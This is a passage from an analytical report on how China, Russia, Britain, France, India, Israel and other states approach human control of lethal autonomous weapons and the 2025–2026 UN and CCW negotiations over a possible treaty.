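China's papers don't specify whether a person must approve each attack or may simply watch a screen. They also don't specify how many drones one operator may supervise, how much time the operator must have to object, or how clearly the operator must see the target. A commander could argue that setting the drone's profile and search area was the necessary interaction. The 2022 paper requires training for the people who develop and use these weapons, but it leaves each country to decide on specific measures according to its "national situation".

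The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is similarly vague, but the Pentagon's directive attaches tests and senior reviews to it. China may have similar procedures but has not shown them to outsiders. Mako adds that blame becomes harder to assign when a weapon is highly autonomous but formally under human control, because the supervisor may have had no real chance to prevent a mistake.

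The requirement that people can suspend a weapon at any time is the most concrete part of the Chinese standard, and it fits a human on the loop better than a human in the loop. Even so, its wording varies. In 2021 China asked countries to make efforts to ensure that people could suspend a weapon, while in 2022 it made this ability part of the definition of an acceptable weapon.

China repeated the general principle in June 2026, when Shen Jian, its ambassador for disarmament, told a United Nations meeting that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Taken literally, "at all times" would rule out the jammed drone. In the same speech, Shen called the military use of AI an irreversible trend, so he was not proposing that armed forces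 give it up.

### "When the conditions are mature"

China's support for a treaty has become more conditional since 2016. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), delivered to the General Assembly's First Committee that October, supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". China said states should first reach consensus on a working characterisation of the weapons, meaning a description of what the rules would be about, and on the scope of the regulation.

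There is a good argument for agreeing on definitions and scope first. States can't usefully ban autonomous weapons while some of them mean an armed robot that teaches itself and others mean a ship's gun. A treaty that the main military powers reject over its definitions might also protect nobody. But negotiators usually settle definitions and scope during negotiations, and much of the bargaining is about them, so requiring agreement beforehand means requiring much of the result before the talks begin. And because the CCW works by consensus, China can itself block the agreement that it says must come first.

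China's conduct in autumn 2025 was consistent with this cautious formula. On 6 November, the First Committee adopted a resolution urging states to complete the elements of an instrument, with 156 states in favour. The United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained, according to the Lieber Institute article. Three weeks later, China's *Working paper* (2025) for a meeting of the CCW parties called the convention the most appropriate forum and supported further expert discussions under the existing mandate, but did not mention a binding instrument.

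### What China accepted in Geneva in 2026

The expert group, including China, adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report characterises lethal autonomous weapons much more broadly than China's five traits do. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained the characterisation to delegates shortly before adoption. It is based on what a system can do, regardless of the purpose its makers designed it for. It covers a weapon that is given only a category of targets and itself determines which objects in that category to attack.

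The example drone clearly qualifies, even with an abort link and a profile that distinguishes tanks from buses. In 2018 China used the five traits to describe lethal autonomous weapons in general, and the drone would not have fit that description.

This was a concession about what the talks cover, but not necessarily about what a treaty would prohibit. Since 2022 China has used the five traits to identify which weapons states should ban within a larger group that they should regulate. It can therefore accept a broad description of the group and still insist that a ban cover only weapons with all five traits. The characterisation is also only a working one, and states accepted the report without prejudice to later discussions.

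The following week, diplomats met to prepare for the November review conference. Austria, South Africa and Switzerland wanted the experts to move on to negotiations. China welcomed the report and supported developing rules within the convention, but for the next step it asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. By China's own formula of October 2025, one of the two conditions had largely been met, since states now had an agreed characterisation, but China did not conclude that it was time for a treaty.

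In October 2026 the General Assembly voted on a call for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea opposed it. China therefore did not vote against it.

At the review conference, China joined the consensus that gave the experts until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible instrument. RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений* ("Russia did not withdraw its objections"), which relays a report in the Guardian, names China among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one. That would go further than anything China had told the preparatory meeting. But the list is rough, since it includes European and NATO states in general, while the article also counts Britain, France, Germany and Turkey among the opponents of a binding law. The article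 doesn't quote a Chinese delegate either, so it is hard to tell whether China wanted binding negotiations to begin at once or merely did not object to them in principle.

Diplomats in that account blamed Russia for dragging out the talks. Activists in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) accused military powers such as Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. China avoided that criticism, but expressing support committed it to nothing, because the conference could not adopt a binding mandate while Russia objected.

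### What Chinese military authors write

Chinese military authors use the word "intelligentized" for warfare in which AI is used throughout reconnaissance, command and weapons. According to Kania, the armed forces expected AI to bring a new "Revolution in Military Affairs", a technical change large enough to alter how armies fight. They were working on drone swarms, electronic warfare and software to help commanders decide.

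Some authors have gone further and written of a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for human minds to follow. Kania used the phrase as the title of an earlier report. If they are right, a commander who insists on approving every step will lose to one who lets machines act, and people will have to limit themselves to supervising or to setting goals in advance. These forecasts are opinions, not orders, and the officers who publish them may be arguing with colleagues who disagree. They do not settle how much authority the armed forces will give machines.

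The military's official dictionary of terms is closer to doctrine. Its 2011 definition of an "artificial intelligence weapon", which Kania quotes, covers any weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The example drone would qualify if its recognition software used AI. The definition applies whether or not anyone can stop the weapon, and a weapon that distinguishes its targets is nearly the opposite of one that kills regardless of target. So the armed forces had a broad, practical concept of these weapons seven years before the diplomats offered their narrow one. However, a dictionary entry doesn't permit or forbid a weapon, and Kania warns that military thinking has moved on since 2011.

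Her evidence suggests that China would be cautious about delegating command authority. She describes a command culture of centralised control and low trust in subordinates, in which commanders hesitate to give people much freedom, let alone machines. In 2018 she thought the armed forces were unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons, partly because the technology was still brittle and complex systems can behave unpredictably. She expected them to be fairly comfortable with a human on the loop, provided the human could reliably keep control.

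This distrust is also political. The Chinese armed forces are the armed wing of the Communist Party, and their duties include upholding the party's rule. Kania mentions a Chinese chatbot whose operators took it offline after it answered "No" when asked whether it loved the party. Officials who could not tolerate that answer would probably be nervous about armed software whose behaviour they could not predict.

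Kania inferred this account of the command culture in 2018 from how the institution works, not from a published Chinese rule. AI has become far more capable since then, which weakens the point about brittle technology. It weakens the point about unpredictability less, because a more capable system isn't necessarily easier to predict or explain.

Distrust of subordinates could also lead to more automation. A headquarters that doubts its junior officers might prefer software that carries out its orders exactly and never improvises, because that would tighten central control. Such a headquarters would want to avoid weapons that learn and change by themselves, the trait that China's list calls "evolution".

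### Cover for development or concern for control?

One reading of the position is that China wants credit for supporting a ban while it develops the weapons and leaves the United States to take the blame. The main evidence is China's narrow definition of the weapons and its proposal to ban only their use, which would let Chinese laboratories and factories continue as before. On 13 April 2018, the day the delegation called for a ban, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The timing suggests a contradiction but does not prove this reading, since the air force and the diplomats may not have coordinated, and holding a contest is not the same as buying the weapons.

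Kania connects this reading to the Chinese military concept of legal warfare, which treats law as something to exploit in a conflict. Its methods include "restriction through law", which means using legal argument to limit and discredit an opponent. A campaign against autonomous weapons could put pressure on democratic governments, whose voters may object to killer robots, while the Chinese government would face much less pressure at home. She offers this only as a possibility worth considering.

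Chinese diplomats have aimed some of their language at the United States. When Li Song, then China's arms control ambassador, presented the 2021 paper, he said that "great powers" in particular should show restraint, and he opposed using AI to seek absolute military superiority, according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. He did not name the United States, but most listeners would have assumed he meant it. China has also been reluctant to sign general promises. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, China and the United States both declined to endorse a non-binding statement that emphasised human control, BTW Media reports. China's refusal is hard to reconcile with its years of statements in favour of human control, though it may have objected to other parts of the text or to the forum.

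On the other reading, Chinese leaders do want people to keep control of weapons, mainly because they want the party to keep control of the armed forces. The command culture that Kania describes supports this. So does China's consistency. It has asked for human control and a means of suspension in papers and speeches from 2021 to 2026, and in 2024 President Xi joined President Biden in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If China were using the five traits only to avoid limits, it would also have had little reason to accept a much broader characterisation in September 2026, when it could have blocked the report.

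But leaders can want political control over weapons without wanting a treaty or protection for civilians. The party could require an abort link on every Chinese drone without asking other countries to do the same, and a drone under reliable command can still hit a civilian bus. Chinese leaders could therefore want both reliable command over their own weapons and international rules loose enough to let them build what they like. The evidence fits this combination better than either reading alone.

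The readings differ on how China would treat weapons that can tell targets apart but that nobody can stop. A government worried mainly about losing control should be willing to ban them. In 2022, however, China reserved the ban for weapons with all five traits and listed the ability to suspend a weapon among the conditions for acceptable systems, where each country chooses its own measures. A Chinese proposal in the next two years for an instrument forbidding any lethal weapon that people cannot stop would be good evidence of real concern. If China insists on all five traits, it will be harder to rebut the suspicion that the ban is a cover.

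## Why does Russia oppose new rules?

Russia does not propose to ban any autonomous weapon, not even the narrow class that China would prohibit. In *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), a working paper for the CCW's experts, and in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia argues that existing law is enough, that the weapons lack an agreed definition, that each state should decide how people control them, and that the CCW is the right place to discuss them. It therefore opposes both a binding treaty and a moratorium. In September 2026, a Russian delegate told the other CCW parties that this position "remains unchanged", according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

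### Is existing law enough?

Russia believes that international humanitarian law, which applies to every weapon, already covers autonomous ones and needs no adapting. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to review the legality of new weapons, and Russia says it does so. But Article 36 does not prescribe a method or oblige a state to publish the results, as Russia pointed out in its 2024 submission. Russia opposes a common procedure and would accept only a voluntary exchange of good practice, so other governments would have no right to check its reviews.

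Russia also argues, as the United States does, that autonomous weapons could spare civilians by aiming more accurately. Both Russian papers list human operators' errors, mental and physical state, and moral, religious and ethical attitudes as factors that can make weapons more harmful. Including moral attitudes is odd because an operator's conscience may prevent an unlawful attack, though prejudices may also lead to one.

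Existing law settles a good deal about the example drone. Its user may not, for instance, launch it with a profile so loose that it will foreseeably hit buses. The law is less clear about a commander who sends the drone into a district where he expects the enemy to jam its abort link. Relying on existing law, one lawyer could argue that the commander had no feasible way to cancel an unlawful attack once the link failed. Another could reply, also from existing law, that the commander knew this in advance and should have chosen a smaller area or a different weapon.

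A defender of Russia's view could answer that the law of war always works through general standards. It sets no minimum distance in metres between a hospital and where a shell may land, and lawyers apply words like "feasible" and "excessive" case by case. That is true, but a gunner usually knows what he is firing at. The drone's commander needs to know how much ignorance about the target is lawful, and the general standards do not specify this.

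Russia acknowledged in 2021 that limits on an autonomous weapon's tasks, targets, duration and area could make the weapon more predictable and so promote compliance with the law. Many supporters of a treaty want to make such limits compulsory, while Russia would leave them to each state.

Some campaigners rely instead on the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience", which treaties cite to protect people where no specific rule applies. Russia replies that these principles cannot be the only basis for banning a weapon, and that attitudes to a technology may change with experience. This reasonably answers an argument based on public revulsion, but it does not address the case of the commander with the jammed drone.

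Gerald Mako makes a different objection in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026). He argues that Russian forces in Ukraine have deliberately attacked civilians with drones under live human control. Clearer rules on autonomy would not have stopped those operators. But Russia's argument depends on each state enforcing existing law on its own forces, and Mako's evidence suggests that Russia has not done so.

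### A definition that leaves out existing weapons

The Russian Federation (2018) told the experts that existing highly automated military systems should not count as lethal autonomous weapons. Its 2024 submission defines such a weapon as a fully autonomous unmanned device, "other than ordnance", intended for combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator".

The example drone probably falls outside this definition, because its operator sets the profile and search area and can call off an attack while the link works. If the drone destroys itself on impact, Russia could also class it as ordnance (ammunition). But the definition does not mention selecting or attacking targets, so it might include an unarmed robot that delivers supplies by itself.

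Like China, Russia wants states to agree first on a definition of autonomous weapons, but its conditions make agreement difficult. It wants a definition that allows for future technology, does not hold back research, makes sense to engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists, and, unlike the ICRC's, does not rely on functions alone.

Russia's arguments could also postpone rules indefinitely if it applied them to each new generation of weapons. While a weapon is in development, Russia can call rules premature, as it did in 2021 and 2024. Once armies use the weapon, Russia can call it an existing automated system that needs no special restrictions.

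The expert group's report of September 2026 contained a working characterisation of these weapons that Russia had accepted. A week later, Russia's delegate welcomed the report and did not complain about definitions, but still saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. If the lack of a definition had been the main obstacle, Russia should have become more open to rules. One speech is limited evidence, but it suggests that the missing definition was more a result of the delay in agreeing rules than a cause of it.

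### Human control on each state's terms

Russia says that people must keep control of autonomous weapons, however advanced, but that each state should choose the "forms and methods" of that control. It rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", which it says has no general relation to law and politicises the talks.

The 2024 submission lists ways to exercise control, including making the weapon reliable, limiting its targets, area and time, testing it in real conditions, training its users, supervising its production, and intervening or switching it off in time. Russia does not specify which of these are necessary. A government could therefore claim that a jammed drone was under human control because engineers had tested it and a commander had set its search area.

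Other parts of the submission are stricter. Russia writes that the control system should allow "a human operator or the upper-level control system" to change how the weapon operates or deactivate it, though it does not say that a person must run the upper-level system. It also recommends continuous monitoring by an operator who can end the mission in an emergency. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with Russia's own definition, under which the operator has no involvement.

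Russia is clearer about responsibility. It holds that the official who assigns the weapon its mission and orders its use must understand how the weapon works and answer for that use. It also holds states, developers and manufacturers responsible for their own decisions. If the example drone killed the passengers of a bus, investigators would know which officer to question. They would still need a standard for how much care the officer should have taken, which Russia leaves to the officer's own government.

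Russia's armed forces declared their own policy on weapons that use AI, a "Concept", on 26 July 2022. That October, the Russian Foreign Ministry (2022) cited it as evidence that Russia considers the issue important, while repeating that existing law was sufficient. Mako describes the Concept as internal guidelines on human accountability for AI-enabled systems, and adds that Russian criminal law punishes breaches of the law of war. These accounts support the principle that a person is accountable for the weapon, but neither shows that a person must approve each attack or mentions anything like the Pentagon's two reviews by senior officials.

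The September negotiations show what Russia means by leaving control to states. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the experts' report on the final day, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. They removed a requirement that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", and a requirement that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack. The Post relied on documents and on three people familiar with the closed talks, and neither government answered its questions. Reliability comes first in Russia's own list of ways to exercise control, so Russia apparently accepts it as good practice but doesn't want it to be an obligation to other states.

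There is also a military reason to avoid firm rules on control, although neither Russian paper mentions it. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator. One remedy is to connect them by fibre-optic cable. Mako reports that Russian forces have used such drones since mid-2025, and that their operators keep live control even under heavy jamming. But the length of the cable limits the drone's range. The other remedy is to let the drone continue without its operator.

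Mako writes that machine vision helps Russian drones navigate and recognise targets in contested areas, but that human commanders still make the final decision to attack. Russia's position would allow it to hand that decision to the drones, which would be prohibited by a rule that people must always be able to stop a weapon.

### Why Russia insists on the CCW

Russia calls the CCW the "optimal forum" and says that taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) described the CCW's expert group as the best forum even for military AI in general. Russia argues that the convention balances humanitarian concerns against defence needs and decides by consensus. In September 2026 the United States called the CCW the "best and most credible forum", and Britain also praised it.

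In October, Russia voted against the General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations, and China abstained. Russia could not stop the resolution, but it can block any decision in the CCW. States have got around this kind of block before, for example by banning cluster munitions in a separate treaty in 2008.

Russia also wants the CCW to limit its work to discussion. The Russian Federation (2024) offered to continue on the basis of a "discussion mandate", and in September 2026 its delegate asked that the expert group "remain a forum for discussions". Austria replied at the same meeting that another mandate to deliberate would not resolve the outstanding issues. A discussion mandate would keep the subject in a forum where Russia has a veto, without making a treaty the goal.

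### How one state can hold up a conference

Under the CCW's consensus rule, the chair proposes a decision, asks whether anyone objects, and adopts it if nobody does. A state can therefore block a treaty mandate by objecting. It can also object to sentences in the final report, or to the agenda or the rules of procedure, which the parties must approve before formal debate can begin. A conference lasts only a few days, so even an objection that the state later drops uses up time.

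Russia's main procedural dispute is over observers, such as campaign groups and the European Union, which attend without being parties. At an annual meeting in November 2023, Russia objected to their participation. The parties then held the whole meeting informally and negotiated its outcome in private, according to *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks.

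The dispute resumed in September 2026, when diplomats met to prepare for the review conference two months later. Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure on condition that observers spoke only about their specialities and did not accuse any party. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia said the confirmation would be "null and void" if observers broke these conditions. It added that its agreement set no precedent.

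On 16 November, the first day of the conference, Russia objected to letting observers take part in the debate. This blocked the agenda and halted proceedings before noon, according to *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*, an Agence France-Presse report in The Straits Times. The president of the conference, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, sent the delegates into informal consultations. Six hours later he still had no solution, and the closed talks had to continue the next day. According to diplomats cited by the Greek outlet Infocom, Russia's objections led to some formal sessions being cancelled. Negotiators argued for hours over a few words and finished after four o'clock on Saturday morning.

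Russia's representative promised the conference "full, positive and constructive support". Folha de Pernambuco's *Rússia atrapalha negociação na ONU para regular armas autônomas* reports that Russia complained of the European Union's "irresponsible behaviour". Parties may reasonably argue about when observers speak, and in September Russia said that it did not oppose their participation in general. Campaigners suspected that it wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Silencing observers would only partly achieve that, because states have criticised Russia too. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that 46 states at a 2024 meeting expressed concern about reports that Russia was breaking its CCW obligations in Ukraine.

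Delay helped Russia, whatever its motive. Governments that wanted a treaty needed a new mandate by the end of the week, so they had more reason to accept weaker wording as time ran out. But Russia also had a reason not to block all agreement. If the CCW had produced nothing, frustrated states might have started negotiations in a forum where Russia had no veto. This may be why Russia let the conference extend the experts' work without deciding what legal form the result would take.

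### Who objected to what

The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, citing advocacy groups, attributes the obstruction "largely" to Russia. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* relays a stronger accusation from unnamed diplomats, who told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks and acted in bad faith, while the American delegates had looked for a way to reach consensus. Some of these diplomats may have represented governments that wanted a treaty, but the stalled agenda supports their account of the delays.

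Opposition to binding rules extended well beyond Russia. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article citing Reuters, reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding approach that about 100 countries supported. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. According to the Guardian, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. Without Russia's procedural objections, the conference would probably have started on time, but it would still have lacked a consensus for a treaty.

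## Where do Britain, France, India, Israel and other military powers stand?

Most of the other military powers accept that people must keep some control over autonomous weapons but would rather not have a treaty specify how much. They have different reasons and set themselves different standards. Britain lets the human role vary with the situation, while Israel counts judgments people made years before the weapon reached a battlefield as part of that role. More than 100 states, including a few with capable armed forces, want binding rules.

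### Britain and "context-appropriate" involvement

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence's June 2022 policy on AI in the armed forces, sets Britain's standard. It does not rule out AI in weapons, but it rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean live supervision or limits that people set in advance. Britain therefore does not require a person to approve every attack (a human "in the loop"), or even to supervise every attack with the power to intervene (a human "on the loop").

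Whether the example drone passes this test could depend on where it is used. In a desert where the only vehicles are the enemy's, British officials might accept setting the profile and search area as enough human involvement, even if jamming could cut the abort link. On the edge of a city, they might insist that an operator watch the drone throughout.

This is sensible, since the risk to a bus depends on where the drone flies. But the British phrase has much the same weakness as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", because officials decide what the context demands. Britain goes further than the United States in calling some weapons unacceptable. However, it defines them as weapons with too little human involvement for the context, so how strict the prohibition is depends on the officials who apply it.

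Britain's Ministry of Defence turned its AI policy into instructions in November 2024 with JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. The directive covers AI systems throughout their life cycle and makes senior officers responsible for how their organisations use them. It applies to more than weapons, including software that recommends targets to a headquarters, which the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 appears to leave out.

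Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 calls for its forces to make much greater use of autonomy and AI. It also proposes a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. Officers could still approve every attack, but if the network sends them more targets in less time, Britain will have to decide how much checking counts as appropriate human involvement.

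Britain has avoided committing to much in Geneva. In September 2026 it asked for a new mandate that "can command broad support" and would keep drawing on legal, military and technical expertise, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. It did not mention negotiations or a binding instrument, and in November the Guardian counted it among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement.

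### France's line between fully and partly autonomous weapons

France draws a different line, between fully and partly autonomous lethal weapons. In April 2021 its defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, published an opinion saying that France should reject fully autonomous weapons but may develop and use partly autonomous ones under conditions.

The committee defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own operating rules beyond the framework people set for it, including its rules on whom to attack, and can act without any human commander assessing the situation. The committee objected that such a weapon would break the chain of command and that nobody could guarantee it would comply with the law of armed conflict. A partly autonomous weapon may identify and attack targets by itself, but only in tasks that commanders have assigned and within the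 limits of time, place and conditions they have set.

The example drone is therefore probably only partly autonomous in French terms, although it attacks without anyone's approval. A commander chose its target profile, area and period, and its software doesn't change them in flight. It would be fully autonomous if it could decide to attack buses too, or extend its search to the next valley. France's rejection of fully autonomous weapons therefore probably doesn't cover this drone.

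The weapons France rejects resemble those China would ban, which also learn beyond what people expected. But the French category is wider, because China would ban such weapons only if they kill indiscriminately and nobody can stop them. France would reject a weapon that rewrote its own targeting rules even if it could tell soldiers from civilians.

France and Germany had by then begun to develop a two-tier proposal based on a similar distinction. They submitted an outline to the expert group in 2021 and a fuller paper with Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden in 2022. States would renounce lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and would regulate other lethal autonomous weapons, for example by limiting their targets and where and how long they operate. The ICRC wants to ban more weapons, including every autonomous weapon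 that targets people, many of which the Franco-German proposal would allow.

By September 2026 the two-tier structure had largely prevailed. According to the same United Nations transcript, France told the other parties that the experts' report confirmed this structure, but that the experts had not settled when a modified weapon needs a new legal review, how far a weapon may change the parameters of its own mission, what tests should involve, or how accountability would work in practice. France's own distinction depends on the question about mission parameters.

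France said that the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would accept any mandate all the parties could support. This is hard to reconcile with the Guardian's account, in which France simply opposed a binding law. *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, an article from the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that France was seeking support for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions. Head Topics is a weak source, but its report fits what France had said in September. Switzerland, which wants a treaty, said that month that it was open to such a mix.

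Germany was vaguer, saying it wanted to deepen work on "a meaningful instrument" without specifying whether it should be binding. With Belgium, France and Singapore, it also wrote a paper for the September meeting that set out options for the next mandate, from extending the existing discussions to negotiating a new instrument. The paper recommended none of them, so the four governments did not have to agree on one.

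### India and the right moment for rules

India has long doubted the need for a new treaty, as Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reported after an earlier review conference. In September 2026, Lex International, a Geneva group that funds campaign work, named India, the United States, Russia and Israel among the "key opponents of negotiations", according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

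India's own language is milder. India called the experts' report a strong and balanced foundation, welcomed its two-tier approach and asked the review conference to endorse it. For the next stage, it wanted a mandate with enough time to continue "deliberations", in which states would compare how they apply the agreed elements at home and exchange good practice.

One of India's reasons is that the technology is still changing, so rules must be able to keep pace with it. Mexico told the same meeting that the fast pace of technology is a reason for states to stop deliberating and negotiate. The main proposals would limit what a weapon may do, such as attack people or run without supervision, and those limits would not depend much on which software it used. India's concern is valid for rules about today's software, which could be obsolete in five years.

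India also does not want rules to hamper its own development, impede legitimate research or stigmatise the technology. NDTV reports that an Indian speaker at a separate UN session warned that rules on AI must not entrench existing technological divides and should give developing countries "equitable access". This fear is understandable, since many technology controls once excluded India. But it is a better argument against export restrictions than against a ban on certain weapons, because a ban would apply equally to states that already had the technology.

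Security is probably the most important reason. India told the September meeting that states "inhabit differing security realities" and that an instrument should take everyone's concerns into account. It did not name a rival, but it was more open about landmines in the same speech, according to another United Nations transcript. India supports the CCW's rules on mines because they balance humanitarian concerns with the defence needs of states, particularly "those with long borders". It has never joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. India guards disputed borders with both China and Pakistan, and it may want to regulate autonomous weapons, as it does mines, without giving them up.

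India stresses human accountability within its own forces and cites a framework it has developed for trustworthy AI in defence. This emphasis, like Russia's on responsibility, establishes who is accountable for an attack but not how much control that person must have.

### Israel counts judgment over a weapon's whole life

Israel has argued in the expert group that people exercise judgment at every stage of a weapon's life. Engineers decide what it can recognise, testers check how it behaves, lawyers review it, and a commander decides where and when to use it. On this view, it is a mistake to look for human control only in the last seconds before an attack.

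Good design and testing can prevent mistakes that an operator might miss. If the example drone's designers trained it on poor pictures of buses, an operator with three seconds to look at a blurred image may not correct the mistake, while a good test would have exposed it before the drone entered service. But every weapon has designers and testers, so a standard that counts their decisions excludes almost no weapons unless it also sets minimum requirements for each stage.

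Israel has stressed the military benefits of autonomous weapons from the start. At the first CCW meeting on the subject, in 2014, it discussed the usefulness of autonomous military robots, according to thevergetoday's *What happened at the UN killer robot debate*. Like the United States, it has argued that greater precision could reduce harm to civilians.

Israel's opposition to a treaty has hardly changed. In 2018 it was one of five states that could not support negotiating one in the CCW "or any other process", according to *Handful of countries including the US and Russia hamper discussions* (2018) by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against these weapons. The others were the United States, Russia, South Korea and Australia. UNN's *The United States, Russia and Israel blocked restrictions on “killer robots”* reports that Israel voted against negotiations in October 2026 and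 opposed binding restrictions again in November.

Israel joined the consensus on the experts' report in September, but reminded the other parties that the text did not prejudge the nature of any instrument and "should be viewed as such". In the same week it complained that terrorist organisations abuse international law. Israel did not connect this complaint to autonomous weapons, but it helps explain its reluctance to accept a new treaty. A government has less to gain from one if it expects its enemies to ignore the law and use the government's compliance against it.

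### Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine

Japan has said for years that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, but The Japan Times named it with the United States among the states that blocked progress towards binding measures at the 2021 review conference. Its statements in September 2026 suggest that this is because it wants norms that are "both universal and effective". It values the CCW because the 128 parties include the major players, whereas a treaty that Japan joined and China didn't would leave China unrestricted.

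South Korea similarly told the September meeting that all major states must take part and that rival processes would undermine the work. It shares Russia's preference for the CCW but, unlike Russia, supports the full participation of observers. Its companies built armed sentry robots for the border with North Korea well before the current advances in AI. The Straits Times reports that North Korea boasted of a torpedo system that uses AI in the week before the November conference.

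Singapore put the argument behind both positions most clearly. It accepted that many people would regard a binding treaty as the "gold standard", but said that a premature one would not be, and that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use these weapons did not join. Supporters of a treaty can point to the ban on anti-personnel mines, which changed the conduct of many armies although the United States, Russia and China never joined it. But armies could give up mines without losing much, and it is less certain that they could do the same with autonomous drones.

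Turkey, a large exporter of drones, has been the most explicit of the four. On 4 September 2026, hours before the experts adopted their report, it stated several reservations. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey holds that the report's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey reads the word "must" in the report as a reminder of duties a state already has. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, which contains many of the detailed rules on attacks, so on this reading it would have fewer duties than most other parties.

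Turkey also said that a weapon may perform autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person has authorised in advance. It opposed any obligation to share source code or training data, and any limit on legitimate research and industry. It also held that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, a position few governments have stated so plainly. Turkey still joined the consensus, which shows that a state gave up little by accepting the report.

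Ukraine fits the pattern least. It builds drones in huge numbers, needs ways to keep them working when Russia jams their radio links, and is fighting for its survival. Yet in November 2026 RBC-Ukraine, relaying the Guardian, named Ukraine among the states that backed a new protocol or were ready to accept one. RBC-Ukraine also reports that Ukrainian operators increasingly assign tasks to groups of drones instead of flying each one. Manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, but expect a person to keep the decision to strike. If people do keep that decision, Ukraine could accept a rule requiring human approval, though perhaps not one requiring a permanent radio link.

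Being ready to accept a protocol is a weak commitment, however. The list also includes Iran, which had abstained in October when the General Assembly called for negotiations. Neither government had to consider the drawbacks of a treaty while Russia was certain to block it.

### Why other states want a treaty

The campaign for a treaty began before the recent advances in AI. At the 2014 meeting, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Vatican called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile formally proposed that states negotiate a binding instrument to ensure "meaningful human control" over the critical functions of weapons.

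Support for negotiations has grown quickly since 2025. In November 2025, 46 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that by September 2026, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Those 70 are a majority of the parties, but well short of consensus. In November a group of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) pressed for a treaty within a year.

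Some of these states fear they will be the targets. The State of Palestine told the September meeting that companies and armies develop and test such weapons mainly on people in the Global South, including Palestinians, and then sell them as "battle-tested". It wants to ban all autonomous systems designed or used to target people. Sri Lanka also wants to ban weapons that target people directly, and any that operate outside human control.

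The 2014 report found that Pakistan voiced more concern than anyone else at that meeting, and suggested that American drone strikes on its territory were the likely reason. This is the reporter's inference, but it is plausible. The people under those drones had no say in how carefully the operators acted, and a treaty would have given their government a standard to appeal to.

Austria's argument is mostly about legal clarity. It fears that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" would weaken international law. The national standards support this concern, since British, Indian and Turkish officers could each launch the example drone after a different amount of checking and still claim to have met the standard. A treaty could require a working abort link or a maximum search area, which would let an investigator establish whether the officer had complied, though some national differences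 would remain.

The United States objected in 2025 that states should work from existing law instead of inventing new concepts of control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Austria replied that new technology sometimes needs a new concept, and that the idea of control was not far from existing law. Austria cited the duty to take precautions in attack, and mentioned the Convention on Cluster Munitions as an earlier case of states introducing new terms.

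Mexico wants a treaty partly because states cut so much from the non-binding text to reach consensus. It had wanted a clearer definition of human judgment and control, better guarantees of predictability, and firmer provisions on tracing decisions and preventing bias. Brazil's delegate argued in November that states were already late, because armed forces were using these weapons. The Philippines said the subject concerns every country and should not be left mainly to the great military powers.

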